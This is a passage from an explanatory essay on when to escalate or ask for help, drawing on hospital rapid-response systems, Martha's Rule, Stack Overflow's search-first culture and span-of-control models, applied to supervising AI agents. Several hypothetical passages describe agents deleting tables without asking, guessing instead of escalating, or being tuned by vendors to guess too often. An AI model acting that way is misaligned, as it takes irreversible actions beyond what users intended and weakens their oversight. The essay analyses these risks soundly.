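| Low | 18 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 92% |

Lowering the threshold finds two more deteriorating patients but adds 98 needless calls. Most calls are needless even at the high threshold, because most patients aren't deteriorating. The extra calls may be acceptable if a review takes ten minutes and a missed patient may die, but staff who answer many needless calls may start to take all calls less seriously.

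A threshold also doesn't guarantee that staff will call. In one survey covered by *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, 21% said they were reluctant to call the emergency team for a patient who met the criteria, and nurses were more reluctant than doctors. Nurses named the doctor covering the ward as the main barrier (62%). A nurse who has to go through that doctor first still faces the hierarchy that the threshold was meant to bypass.

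Scores miss some patients too. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers requests for an urgent review that patients, their relatives or carers, or their nurses and doctors made through a separate route. Between June 2025 and March 2026, 2,255 of these requests concerned acute deterioration in a patient with an earlier recorded score. The table shows what followed these requests.

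| Result of the review | Score was high enough to require escalation | Score was too low |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive or specialist care | 90 (21%) | 254 (14%) |
| Other change in treatment | 270 (62%) | 994 (55%) |
| Advice only | 79 (18%) | 568 (31%) |
| All reviews | 439 | 1,816 |

In 81% of these cases, the score would not have led to a call, yet more than two-thirds of those patients then had their treatment changed or were moved to another level of care. A fixed threshold therefore misses some patients whom a worried person notices. This doesn't mean that scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients. When a score works, staff respond and nobody needs the separate route, so these figures leave out most of its successes. The 439 patients in the other column had scores that should already have brought help, but somebody still felt the need to ask again.

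### Martha's Rule

That separate route is Martha's Rule, which England introduced after Martha Mills's parents campaigned for it. Staff must ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. Patients, families and staff can also request a rapid review from a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. It isn't a statute, but Mondaq's *What Is Martha's Rule, And How Can It Protect Your Rights?* says the standard NHS contract requires hospital trusts to implement it by March 31, 2027.

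Martha's Rule takes away the ward team's control over whether a concern goes further but, unlike the Harvard list, doesn't oblige anyone to call. If a junior doctor wrongly thinks a patient is stable, the patient's mother can get a second team to look. A junior doctor or nurse can do the same when a senior colleague dismisses their concern.

Patients, families and staff made 19,177 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026). *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, cites NHS England figures for the same period showing that 5,660 of the calls concerned acute deterioration. These led to 749 transfers to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 other changes in treatment, so about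 18% of all calls had one of these results.

The more detailed figures from NHS England run to March 2026 and show who called:

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Staff were right about deterioration twice as often as families, as we'd expect from their training. But a high success rate can also mean that people call only when they are nearly certain. In March 2026, staff at 216 reporting hospital sites made 156 calls, fewer than one per site, although many sites were still introducing the scheme. Either few staff felt ignored by their colleagues that month, or some were still reluctant to go over a colleague's head.

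The number of unnecessary calls depends on what counts as unnecessary. Of the 9,145 calls that weren't about acute deterioration, 37% raised another clinical concern, such as delayed medication, and 37% were about poor communication. Those callers had often found a real problem, but not the kind of emergency the route is for. Non-clinical concerns, referrals to another service and miscellaneous calls made up 18% of all calls. Among the deterioration calls, 42% ended with advice and no change in treatment.

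The burden seems modest so far. July's record comes to about eight calls per site, or one every four days. Seven hospital trusts tested the scheme in their emergency departments and received 69 calls. NHS England reports that the trusts needed no additional clinical staff. Merope Mills, Martha's mother, says in NHS England's *Over 10000 calls to Martha's Rule* (2026) that people are not overusing the process.

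It's less clear how many lives the rule has saved. NHS England records what happened after each call but has no comparison with similar patients for whom nobody called. Some of the patients who moved to intensive care would have gone there a few hours later anyway, though for some of them the earlier move may have saved their lives. A national evaluation of outcomes and staffing is still to come, according to NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026).

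### Triggers for agents

The Harvard list works for a resident who overestimates her ability, because she has to call about a transfusion however sure she is that she can manage. A developer can guard against an AI agent's overconfidence in the same way. For example, the software can require approval through a permission prompt before the agent deletes any database, so the agent has to stop whether it is 80% or 99.9% sure that the user meant staging_old. The software can also enforce this by blocking the command, whereas a hospital relies on the resident to call.

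But a developer can only require approval for situations that somebody thought to list. Suppose the list covers deleting databases, and the agent wants to remove some old tables in staging_2024 that are used for a finance report once a year. Nothing on the list applies, so the agent deletes them without asking. The developer could add "ask whenever you are unsure", as the Harvard hospitals did when they made a resident's own concern a reason to call, but that instruction would again depend on the agent noticing its own doubt.

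## Search before you ask: the rule of technical communities

The Harvard hospitals wanted residents to ask sooner, but online communities of programmers have long told people to look for an answer before asking. A question there takes the time of volunteers who have usually never met the person asking. If she guesses wrong instead, she mostly harms herself, although other people with the same problem also miss an answer they could have found later.

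### The rule and the reasons for it

The best-known version of the rule is Raymond and Moen's 2001 guide, *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*. It tells people to search the forum's archives and the web, read the manual and the FAQ, experiment, ask a skilled friend and, if they can program, read the source code before asking. When they do ask, they should show what they tried and what they learned.

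Raymond and Moen argue that expertise is plentiful but experts have little time to reply, so a good question takes as little of that time as possible. They also want people to describe their goal, not just the step they are stuck on. For example, someone who asks how to enter a color code in a drawing program may be trying to replace all the colors in an image, and an expert who knows this might suggest a better tool.

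Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, began enforcing this etiquette. Its *Asking Better Questions* (2010) announced that new users would have to click through a page of five rules before their first question. The site was receiving more than 2,000 questions a day, and its managers feared that careless ones would drive away experts. They called asking "a privilege, not a right" and began blocking accounts with a history of poor questions.

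People who want help with faulty code must also supply a minimal reproducible example, which is the shortest code that produces the same fault. According to *Producing a Minimal, Reproducible Example (MRE) for Rust code*, a question without one is off-topic and other users are likely to close it, which stops new answers. A programmer estimates in Dask's *Minimal Bug Reports* (2018) that preparing an example often takes 10 to 30 minutes, even for a simple problem.

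That can be time well spent if enough people read the question. Suppose the example takes the asker 20 minutes and saves two minutes for everyone who tries to help. With ten helpers, the time saved equals the time spent, and with more helpers, the group saves time overall. If only one manager reads the question, the asker has spent 20 minutes to save the manager two. So the rule suits a public forum much better than an office.

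An example also lets helpers answer the question, because they can run the code instead of guessing what it looks like. The asker may find the fault while cutting the code down. Skeet (2010), a programmer known for his many answers on Stack Overflow, writes that people are more willing to help someone who has visibly made an effort. This fits Rowsey's finding that an employee looked more competent if he had worked on a problem before asking about it.

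### What the rule cost

Beginners find the rule hardest to follow. Yihui (2017), in *The Minimal Reprex Paradox*, estimates that he has reminded users of his software about 500 times to include a reproducible example, and expects to do so 5,000 more times. His explanation is that beginners don't know what information developers need. Beginners have the same problem when they search, because they may not know the technical term that would find the answer.

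The tone of the advice made matters worse. Raymond and Moen call people who won't do their homework "losers". Jeff Atwood, who later co-founded Stack Overflow, mocked the guide in Coding Horror's *Don't Ask Us Questions. We'll Just Ignore You* for expecting people to read 10,289 words before asking anything. *5 ways to answer questions the open source way* complains that the guide covers only the duties of askers, not how to answer helpfully. That is slightly unfair to the 2014 edition, which has a section on answering, though only near the end.

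Atwood and his co-founder Joel Spolsky accepted easy questions. Spolsky recalls on his blog, Joel on Software (2018), that he once tried to show beginners were welcome by asking how to move the turtle in Logo, a programming language for children. The question caused an argument, and Atwood explained that simple questions were fine but questions asked without effort or research were not. A beginner who is criticized for not making an effort can easily think the complaint is about ignorance.

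Stack Overflow (2018) admitted that too many people found the site hostile or elitist, "especially newer coders, women, people of color". Users scolded newcomers for not explaining what they had tried, and voted down duplicate questions. The company mostly blamed itself, saying it had trained users to point out mistakes without giving newcomers enough guidance to avoid them. It planned to test a form for beginners with separate boxes for the result they wanted, the result they got, the shortest code that reproduces the problem and what they had tried.

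Enforcing the rule by closing duplicate questions can hurt even when it is well meant. When an expert closes a question and links to an earlier answer, the asker gets her solution and learns that searching would have been quicker. But Skeet (2018), in *Stack Overflow Culture*, thinks she may well conclude that the site is full of "traffic cop" moderators, however polite the expert was.

It's hard to say how many people the rule turned away, because someone who decides not to ask leaves no record. The available figures are indirect:

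- **New users:** In a sample of 968 posts from new users, 49% ran into obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) takes this figure from Wikipedia. A question can go unanswered for many reasons, so the search-first rule doesn't account for all of these cases.
- **Closed questions:** Users had closed 52 of the 779 questions examined in *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023), or just under 7%. One closed question had 49,471 views, so closure doesn't mean that nobody else wanted the answer. The sample covers a single narrow topic.
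- **Women:** A 2016 paper quoted in The Register's *if dev == woman then dont_be(asshole)* (2018) found that women made up 20% of visitors but only 5.8% of active contributors. If both figures are right, a male visitor was about four times as likely as a female visitor to contribute. The paper called the atmosphere disrespectful to people who aren't men, but the figures don't separate the effect of the search-first rule from that of sexism.

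*From Asking to Answering* (2020) describes established users' frustration with "help vampires", who ask questions they could have answered themselves with a little effort. The share of unanswered, deleted and moderated questions was rising, which the paper takes as a sign of falling quality. It could equally mean that moderators had become stricter.

### After the chatbots

Far fewer people now ask on Stack Overflow at all. PPC Land gives these totals from the site's public database:

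| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the peak year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 969 questions on Stack Overflow for September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Recent counts differ between copies of the database. For June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 questions and Cornelißen 1,705. The counts also leave out deleted questions, but the decline is clear despite both problems.

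The annual total fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and by another 92% in the next three years. Hostility was a problem well before 2018, so it can't by itself explain why the fall became so steep after 2022. It may help explain why people left so readily once a chatbot could answer them without closing their question as a duplicate. Some of the earlier decline may have happened because the rule was working, since a larger archive gives people who search first less reason to ask.

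Activity on Stack Overflow dropped by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, and the decline was concentrated among newer users, according to earlier studies cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from 33% of the total to about 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The number of advanced questions still fell sharply, by more than 80% if Python questions declined at the same rate as the site as a whole.

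These figures can't show whether beginners left because chatbots are good at easy questions or because beginners disliked how people treated them. Reddit gives some support to the second explanation. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) looked at communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly. Monthly posts there rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to other communities, and the margin of error excludes a decline of more than 3.4%. So people don't necessarily stop asking each other when a chatbot can answer. But chatbots became useful for programming especially early, which could also explain why Reddit was different.

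Smaller forums have also declined, even with better-prepared questions. On a sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The later questions contained more error messages and code, but the typical wait for a first answer grew from 3.4 to 12.8 hours, and askers resolved a smaller share of the questions that got answers. That share had been falling since 2016, and the number of experts also fell for at least part of that time.

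Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a Stack Overflow vice president who says predictions of the site's death confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. The vice president has a point, since the archive remains and the counts don't measure how many people read it. But a programmer who gets an answer privately from a chatbot adds nothing to the archive for the next person to find.

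### Does the rule suit agents?

An AI agent can follow most of Raymond and Moen's list in minutes, so it has little excuse for asking about something already on record. Its question usually goes to one user, so searching first saves less of other people's time than it would on a forum, but the search also takes very little time. However, a search won't reveal an intention that nobody wrote down.

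*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how different kinds of missing information affect agents. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting directory permissions, into seven versions each. One version contains everything the agent needs. In the other six, the goal (what to produce), the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files to leave alone) are missing or vague. In one version with the goal removed, the request named a file but didn't say to count its lines.

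Huang and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input). Across 20,160 runs, nobody replied when an agent asked a question. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task.

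The table averages the removed and blurred versions. A run counts as a success if the agent finished the task without breaking a constraint. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and their number is a rough measure of how much work it did.

| What was unclear | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 77% | – | 107,000 |
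| Goal | 20% | 19% | 34% | 123,000 |
| Context | 26% | 24% | 32% | 174,000 |
| Constraints | 75% | 17% | 20% | 132,000 |

Replies would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by about 8 when the context was. The estimates for finishing the task are almost the same. The estimated gains probably differ mostly because agents asked about goals more often, not because goals are twice as important. Agents with complete information did 58 points better than agents with unclear goals and 53 points better than agents with unclear context, which are similar gaps.

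Agents also seem to notice a missing goal more readily than an ambiguous one. Replies would add 24 points when the goal was missing but only 7 when it was ambiguous. Judging by these gains, agents probably asked in about a third of the runs with a missing goal and a tenth of those with an ambiguous one.

The results for context suggest that agents shouldn't search indefinitely. Agents used 62% more tokens when the context was unclear and still succeeded only 24% of the time. Huang and colleagues think the agents may have spent much of the extra effort finding and comparing possible data sources. Replies would save about 8,000 tokens per run when the context was ambiguous, but only about 600 when it was missing. When the goal was missing, replies would increase token use by 18,000, probably because the agent could then do work it had abandoned.

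Neither searching nor asking helped much with constraints. When Huang and colleagues removed a constraint entirely from the request, agents finished 78% of the tasks but succeeded in none, because every finished run broke the missing rule. This scoring is harsh, but the difficulty is real, because an agent that can finish a task without knowing a rule has little reason to look for one or ask whether one exists.

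These estimates assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then does as well as if it had known from the start. Real replies are often less complete. If 43% of them left out the crucial fact, as in the planning experiment by Tang and colleagues, the gain for goals would fall from 15 points to about 9.

How often an agent asks also depends heavily on its harness. With the same models, agents asked in 27% of underspecified runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 9–11% in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without training a new model.

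### A well-prepared question

Suppose the agent told to "clean up the old staging database" has searched the server and still doesn't know what the manager wants. It could write:

> You asked me to clean up the old staging database, and two databases fit. Nothing has connected to staging_old since March. Nothing has connected to staging_2024 in the past month either, but a finance script refers to it. I found no note on whether you want old databases deleted. Should I (1) delete staging_old, (2) keep it but remove its unused tables, or (3) do something else? I suggest the first. I'll back up staging_old now and change nothing until you reply.

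The manager can see what the agent checked, so he doesn't need to reply "Have you looked at the logs?" The findings let him correct a mistake, and the mention of a finance script may remind him of a report that runs once a year. He can answer with a single number. Without the third option, he might choose one of the other two even if he wanted something else, such as cleaning up both databases.

Stating a default lets him know what the agent will do if he is in a meeting all afternoon and doesn't reply. Here the default should be harmless, because he may not have read the message. If the agent writes "I'll delete staging_old at five o'clock unless you object" and gets no reply, deleting it would still be a guess. For an easily reversible step, such as changing the wording of a draft, the agent can reasonably go ahead with its best guess.

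Preparation makes more questions worth asking. A bare "Which database do you mean?" might take the manager three minutes to answer, since he has to look at the server himself, while the prepared version might take him one. If a wrong deletion takes 60 minutes to repair, the shorter answer time raises the confidence the agent needs before guessing, from 95% to about 98%.

The agent can also share too much or search for too long. Raymond and Moen warn against dumping large amounts of code or data into a request for help, and a manager won't want to read 200 lines of connection logs. The agent should also stop searching once it is clear that only he knows the answer. Huang and colleagues recommend that agents ask before any step that depends on the missing information, which lets the agent work on the backup while it waits.

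## Who should solve the problem: knowledge hierarchies and cheap escalation

A manager with one agent can answer a well-prepared question in a minute. If he has twenty agents, their questions could fill his day, so he needs to decide which problems they should bring to him and which they should learn to solve themselves. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models the same decision for human workers and the experts who help them.

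### Common problems below, rare ones above

Often a worker has to try a problem to find out that she can't solve it, and then doesn't know who can. Garicano showed that a company should then train its workers to solve the most common or easiest problems and have them pass the rest up to someone who specializes in hard ones. Economists call this management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Companies don't need such a hierarchy when it is easy to see who can solve a problem, as when someone with an electrical fault calls an electrician.

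Workers should learn the common problems. If a common problem and a rare one take equally long to learn, a worker who learns the common one instead of the rare one will ask fewer questions with no extra training.

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, give a simplified version of the model. Let F be the share of problems a worker can solve, so that she passes up 1 − F. Let h be the fraction of a helper's day that her questions would take if she passed up everything. She then uses h(1 − F) of the helper's day, and one helper can serve

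1 / (h(1 − F))

workers. This number is the helper's span of control.

The company also chooses F. It should keep training a worker until the next type of problem would take more effort to learn than it would save the helper. Suppose one type comes up 0.6 times a day and takes the helper five minutes each time. That is three minutes a day, or ten hours over 200 working days. If the worker can learn to solve it in eight hours, the training is worthwhile within the year, even if her time is as valuable as the helper's.

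The formula assumes that the worker recognizes every problem she can't solve, and that the helper can solve it and knows everything the workers know. It also assumes that every question takes the helper equally long, and that the helper is always busy but nobody has to wait for an answer. It leaves out the time the worker spends asking.

### Sixteen agents or thirty-two

Suppose each agent meets 30 problems a day and passes 20% of them to a human supervisor, who needs five minutes to answer each one. Each agent takes 6 × 5 = 30 minutes of the supervisor's time, so a supervisor with 480 minutes a day can serve 16 agents. In the formula, h is 30 × 5 / 480 = 0.3125, and the number of agents is 1 / (0.3125 × 0.2) = 16.

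| Share the agent passes up | Questions per agent per day | Supervisor's minutes per agent | Agents per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 60 | 8 |
| 20% | 6 | 30 | 16 |
| 10% | 3 | 15 | 32 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 3 | 160 |

An agent that improves from solving 80% of its problems to solving 90% gets only an eighth more done by itself, but its supervisor can serve twice as many agents. Small improvements in an already good agent can therefore greatly increase how many agents a person can supervise.

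The last row may be the most realistic. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates mixed teams of people and agents, takes its escalation rates from Baumann and colleagues' usage data, in which agents escalated between 1% and 3% of the time. Even its pessimistic scenario keeps the 3% rate and raises only the agents' cost. At these rates, according to the formula, one supervisor can handle about 100 to 320 agents.

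That is hard to believe. An agent that rarely escalates may be solving nearly everything, or it may be guessing. The agents in the AM-Bench experiment seldom asked for missing information, although they usually failed without it. Usage data show only the share of problems that an agent escalates, but the formula requires the share that it can't solve.

### Cheap messages and cheap manuals

Workers solve fewer problems themselves when new technology makes it easier to ask a helper, and more when it makes it easier to learn the answer. Take the worker who needs eight hours to learn to solve a problem that would otherwise take the helper ten hours a year. If video calls halve the time each answer takes, training her would save the helper only five hours a year, so the company should let her pass the problem to the helper. If a better manual then cuts the training to four hours, she should learn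 to solve it.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, ambassadors could decide matters of war and peace because consulting their government took too long. Now they can consult it easily, so they decide much less. Nurses with good access to medical information, by contrast, can diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor.

Easier access to knowledge also widens the helper's span of control, since workers ask less. Faster communication could widen or narrow it. If the supervisor's answers took 2.5 minutes instead of five, he could serve 32 agents instead of 16, as long as they still passed 20% of their problems up to him. If they passed up 40%, he could serve only 16, and if they passed up more than that, he could serve even fewer.

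Teaching a team of agents can take much less effort than teaching a team of people. Sixteen workers who each need eight hours of training need 128 hours, but sixteen agents can all read the same written instruction. If a recurring problem produces 0.6 questions per agent per day, it takes the supervisor 48 minutes a day. Spending half an hour writing down the answer would save the supervisor time on the first day, provided the agents apply it correctly. A written answer works for a standing preference such as "archive old databases instead of deleting them", but not for what the manager meant by a particular instruction.

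### A test in manufacturing firms

Bloom and colleagues tested the two effects on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers phoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters. They also asked who decided on hiring, new products and sales; how much control workers had over their pace and tasks; and how many people reported directly to the manager. The researchers combined the answers with a commercial survey of the firms' software and networks.

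They used two technologies to represent easier access to knowledge. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software helps plant managers by putting a company's data on orders, stocks, staff and finances into one system. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps workers solve production problems. They used intranets, which connect a company's sites, to represent easier communication.

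| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | Plant manager's span |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | More | Not in the main test | Not in the main test |
| CAD/CAM | Not in the main test | More | Wider |
| Intranet | Less | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP, and about 0.19 less in firms with an intranet. These opposite results are the best evidence for the model, because the main rival theories predict that both technologies would change autonomy in the same direction, increasing it if they mattered mostly by helping departments coordinate and reducing it if they mattered mostly by giving headquarters information about the plants.

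The economy-wide effects would be modest. Bloom and colleagues calculated what would happen if 60% more firms had each technology, roughly the gap in computer investment between Europe and the United States. Wider use of ERP would raise average plant manager autonomy by 0.04 standard deviations. Wider use of CAD/CAM would increase the average span by only 0.4%, partly because few firms used it to begin with.

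Companies that already give plant managers more freedom might also be more likely to buy ERP, so the researchers used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, is based. Firms nearer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and distance shouldn't otherwise affect who makes decisions. ERP also increased autonomy by this method, but in several versions the effect was 1.7 to 1.9 standard deviations, about nine or ten times the simple association. Bloom and colleagues suggest that errors in the data made the simple comparison understate the effect. They also admit that distance predicted ERP less strongly than they would have liked, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

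The study measured who made decisions, not how many questions workers asked or how long the answers took. It supports the idea that the two kinds of technology differ but doesn't test the span formula directly.

### Agents as workers and as helpers

In the basic model, the company decides who works and who helps. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) instead lets people with different skills choose how much to learn and whether to work alone or in an organization, then derives their positions and wages from those choices. In models of this kind, the most knowledgeable people become helpers, because a helper can use the same knowledge on many workers' problems. The best helpers work with the best workers, who ask less often, so each helper can support a larger team.

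In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), Ide and Talamàs added AI agents that can do the work themselves or answer people's questions. All the agents have the same knowledge, and a company can run as many copies as its computing power allows. Ide and Talamàs assume computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how many agents can work with people. In their numerical examples, where h is 0.5, one person can support about 3.5 agents if each agent solves 42.5% of problems alone, and about 13 if each solves 85%.

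The effect on human helpers depends on how much the agents know. If the agents know about as much as the previous human workers, the most knowledgeable experts switch to supporting agents. These experts have smaller teams than before, because they used to help the best human workers, who asked less than the agents do. The least knowledgeable of the existing helpers get larger teams. If the agents know as much as the previous helpers, the agents answer some of the questions, and some human helpers go back to ordinary work. The remaining helpers all have larger teams than before.

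A company that replaces its best junior staff with cheaper agents may therefore leave its senior staff with less time, even though each agent is useful. Ide and Talamàs support their predictions mainly with anecdotes, such as reports that junior analysts in investment banking have less contact with senior partners. Nobody seems to have tested the predictions about team size yet.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds the time experts spend overseeing AI's answers. An expert still gets the problems that neither the worker nor the AI can solve, but she also has to check the problems where the AI gave guidance and take over some of them. To see the effect on the span, suppose 16 workers each meet 30 problems a day and pass six up to the expert, which takes 30 minutes of her time per worker. Then suppose an AI can handle four of those six. The expert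 spends one minute checking each of the four, and one in ten needs a full five-minute answer.

| | Problems for the AI | Problems for the expert | Expert's minutes per worker | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 6 | 30 | 16 |
| AI, same workers | 4 | 2 | 16 | 30 |
| AI, less trained workers | 16 | 2 | 34 | 14 |

With an AI to consult, the company can save money by hiring workers who know less. The paper finds that this can make the span drop suddenly when the company adopts AI. In the made-up numbers in the last row, the expert spends so much time checking that she can serve fewer workers than she could without AI. The company may still gain if it saves enough on wages.

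All these models rank knowledge on a single scale, so a helper can solve everything a worker can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets people and AI each solve problems the other can't. This fits the database example better, because the agent may know far more about databases than the manager, but only the manager knows which database he meant. Even in this model, the supply of human time limits how many hierarchies of people and AI can form.

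The difference matters when a company sets up a more capable agent to answer the others' questions. Suppose four of the six questions an agent asks each day are technical and two are about what the user wants. If the stronger agent can answer all the technical ones, the supervisor's time per agent falls from 30 minutes to ten, and he can serve 48 agents. Making the stronger agent even better at programming would not raise that number further.

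### Free to send, slow to answer

An agent can send a question in a moment, but a supervisor still has to read it, recall the task and decide, which might take five minutes. In Bloom and colleagues' terms, faster messaging lowers h only if it also shortens that time.

This means that an agent can't judge from its own task alone whether a question is worthwhile. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer at most one question per period. One agent's question may delay another's, so whether an agent should ask depends on how busy the person is and what the other agents need. A coding agent, for example, might find a program's intended behavior in its tests or the record of past bugs, which would leave the person more time for questions that agents can't answer from records. Some companies already adjust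 for this. The paper describes customer-service agents at OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, whose thresholds for escalating can change when staff are short.

The span formula leaves out waiting, so it overstates how many agents a supervisor can comfortably serve. Sixteen agents would fill his whole day if each question arrived just as he finished the previous one. In practice, three questions may arrive at once and then none for half an hour, and he can't recover the idle time. The table uses a standard queueing formula to show the average wait before he starts on a question. The formula assumes that questions arrive at random, answers vary in length around an average of five minutes, and agents go on with other work while they wait.

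| Agents | Share of the supervisor's time used | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 12 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 14 | 88% | 35 minutes |
| 15 | 94% | 75 minutes |

With 16 agents, the queue would keep growing. If agents stopped work while they waited, the queue couldn't grow forever, but more and more of them would be idle. The wait may not matter much when computing power is plentiful and nothing is urgent, but it matters a lot if one of the questions is about a website that is down. The supervisor therefore shouldn't simply answer questions in the order they arrive.

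The five minutes also need to include the time he takes to return to his own work after the interruption. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that a person must be able to oversee the agents without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and that the right number of agents depends on the goal and the field. A supervisor giving his ninetieth answer of the day may well approve a deletion he would have questioned in the morning.

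### Agents that don't know they are wrong

The most doubtful assumption for AI agents is that a worker knows which problems she can't solve. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass a question to a senior one. While working, the junior agent estimates whether its answer will be right, using signals such as how uncertain it is about the next word. It then applies the usual rule for asking, with the senior agent's computing time and the delay counted against asking. According to the paper, these signals are only evidence, because a model can be confidently wrong.

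Such mistakes don't appear in the span formula. Suppose 5% of the 24 problems that each agent solves alone are wrong. With 16 agents, that is about 19 mistakes a day that nobody has asked about. Suppose the agents then halve their questions from six to three a day. If they have learned to solve the other three problems, the supervisor can serve 32 agents with little harm. If they are guessing and get half of those three wrong, by the formula he can still serve 32 agents, but they will make 48 more mistakes a day.

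He could find the mistakes by checking the agents' work. If he spent one minute on each problem an agent solved alone, each agent would take 24 minutes of checking on top of 30 minutes of answers, and he could serve only eight agents. Halving the questions would then raise that number to 11, whereas without checking it would raise it from 16 to 32. So agents that ask less save a supervisor little time if he has to check everything.

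He could save time by checking only the actions that would be hard to undo, much as the Harvard hospitals listed the events that always required a call. If three of the 24 problems involve such an action, he needs 33 minutes per agent and can serve 14. The other 21 go unchecked, so this only makes sense if mistakes in them are easy to fix and someone eventually notices those mistakes.

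## What a question costs the user, and whether agents take it into account

The supervisor with sixteen agents spends five minutes on each question. He may also lose his train of thought and eventually his patience, and the agent's work may stop until he replies. In the cases about people, the person asking bore much of the loss. Newcomers expected to look incompetent, and junior doctors tried to protect their credibility. A question can't damage an agent's career or embarrass it in front of colleagues, so the user's annoyance replaces the asker's embarrassment as a drawback of asking.

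A junior doctor who doesn't call for help spares herself while the patient bears the risk. An agent's user usually bears both the interruption and most of the damage from a wrong guess, which should make the decision easier to get right. An agent that applied the ask-or-guess rule on the user's behalf would have no reason of its own to ask too rarely. The company that sells the agent might have one, because users notice a tiresome question immediately but may not discover a wrong guess for weeks. If the company mainly watches for complaints, it could end up with an agent that guesses too much.

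The remedies also differ, because an agent doesn't hold back out of nerves. A friendlier manager may get more questions from a nervous newcomer. With an agent, developers can change the training, instructions or harness, and to do that sensibly they need some idea of how much a question burdens the user.

### Interruption and delay

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, lists three drawbacks of clarifying questions: they interrupt the user, delay the work until he replies, and, if there are too many, reduce his trust in the agent. Researchers have studied interruption the longest, because psychologists were working on it well before anyone had an agent.

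*Souffleur* (2026), a paper on displays for voice assistants, summarizes the older experiments on interruptions. Office workers already switch between activities every few minutes. People finish interrupted work faster than uninterrupted work, but with more stress and effort. After an alert, they often take many minutes to return to what they were doing. The usual explanation is that a goal fades from memory while attention is elsewhere, and the person then has to recall it. Reminders in the surroundings, a warning before the interruption, or a moment to rehearse the goal can speed up recall.

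The finding about speed is a reason to measure the burden in more than minutes, because a researcher who timed only the interrupted task might conclude that interruptions help.

A question may also take up more of the user's time than it seems to, because users are slow to return to their work afterwards. The database example allowed three minutes for a question. If the manager needs another nine to get back into his own work, c is 12 minutes. When a mistake takes 60 minutes to repair, the confidence the agent needs before guessing then falls from 95% to 80%. As with a user who dislikes questions, the effect is much smaller when a mistake is serious. If the repair takes 600 minutes, the threshold falls only from 99.5% to 98%.

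The slow return to work is also a reason to ask questions together. With the same numbers, three separate questions would take 36 minutes of the manager's time, while three questions in one message would take 18, because he would return to his work only once. A question that arrives while he is still thinking about the task probably disturbs him less than the same question an hour later. The experiments were not about agents, though, and an alert about something unrelated may be more disruptive than a question about a job he has just assigned.

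How well people tolerate an interruption depends on how busy and engaged they are. A colleague can see that a manager is on the phone, but an agent usually can't tell that its user is busy unless the user has told it or given it access to a calendar.

How long a question delays the work depends mostly on whether the user is still there to answer it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. After 45 seconds, most users are probably still at the screen. But by early January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and after that long many users will have gone to do something else.

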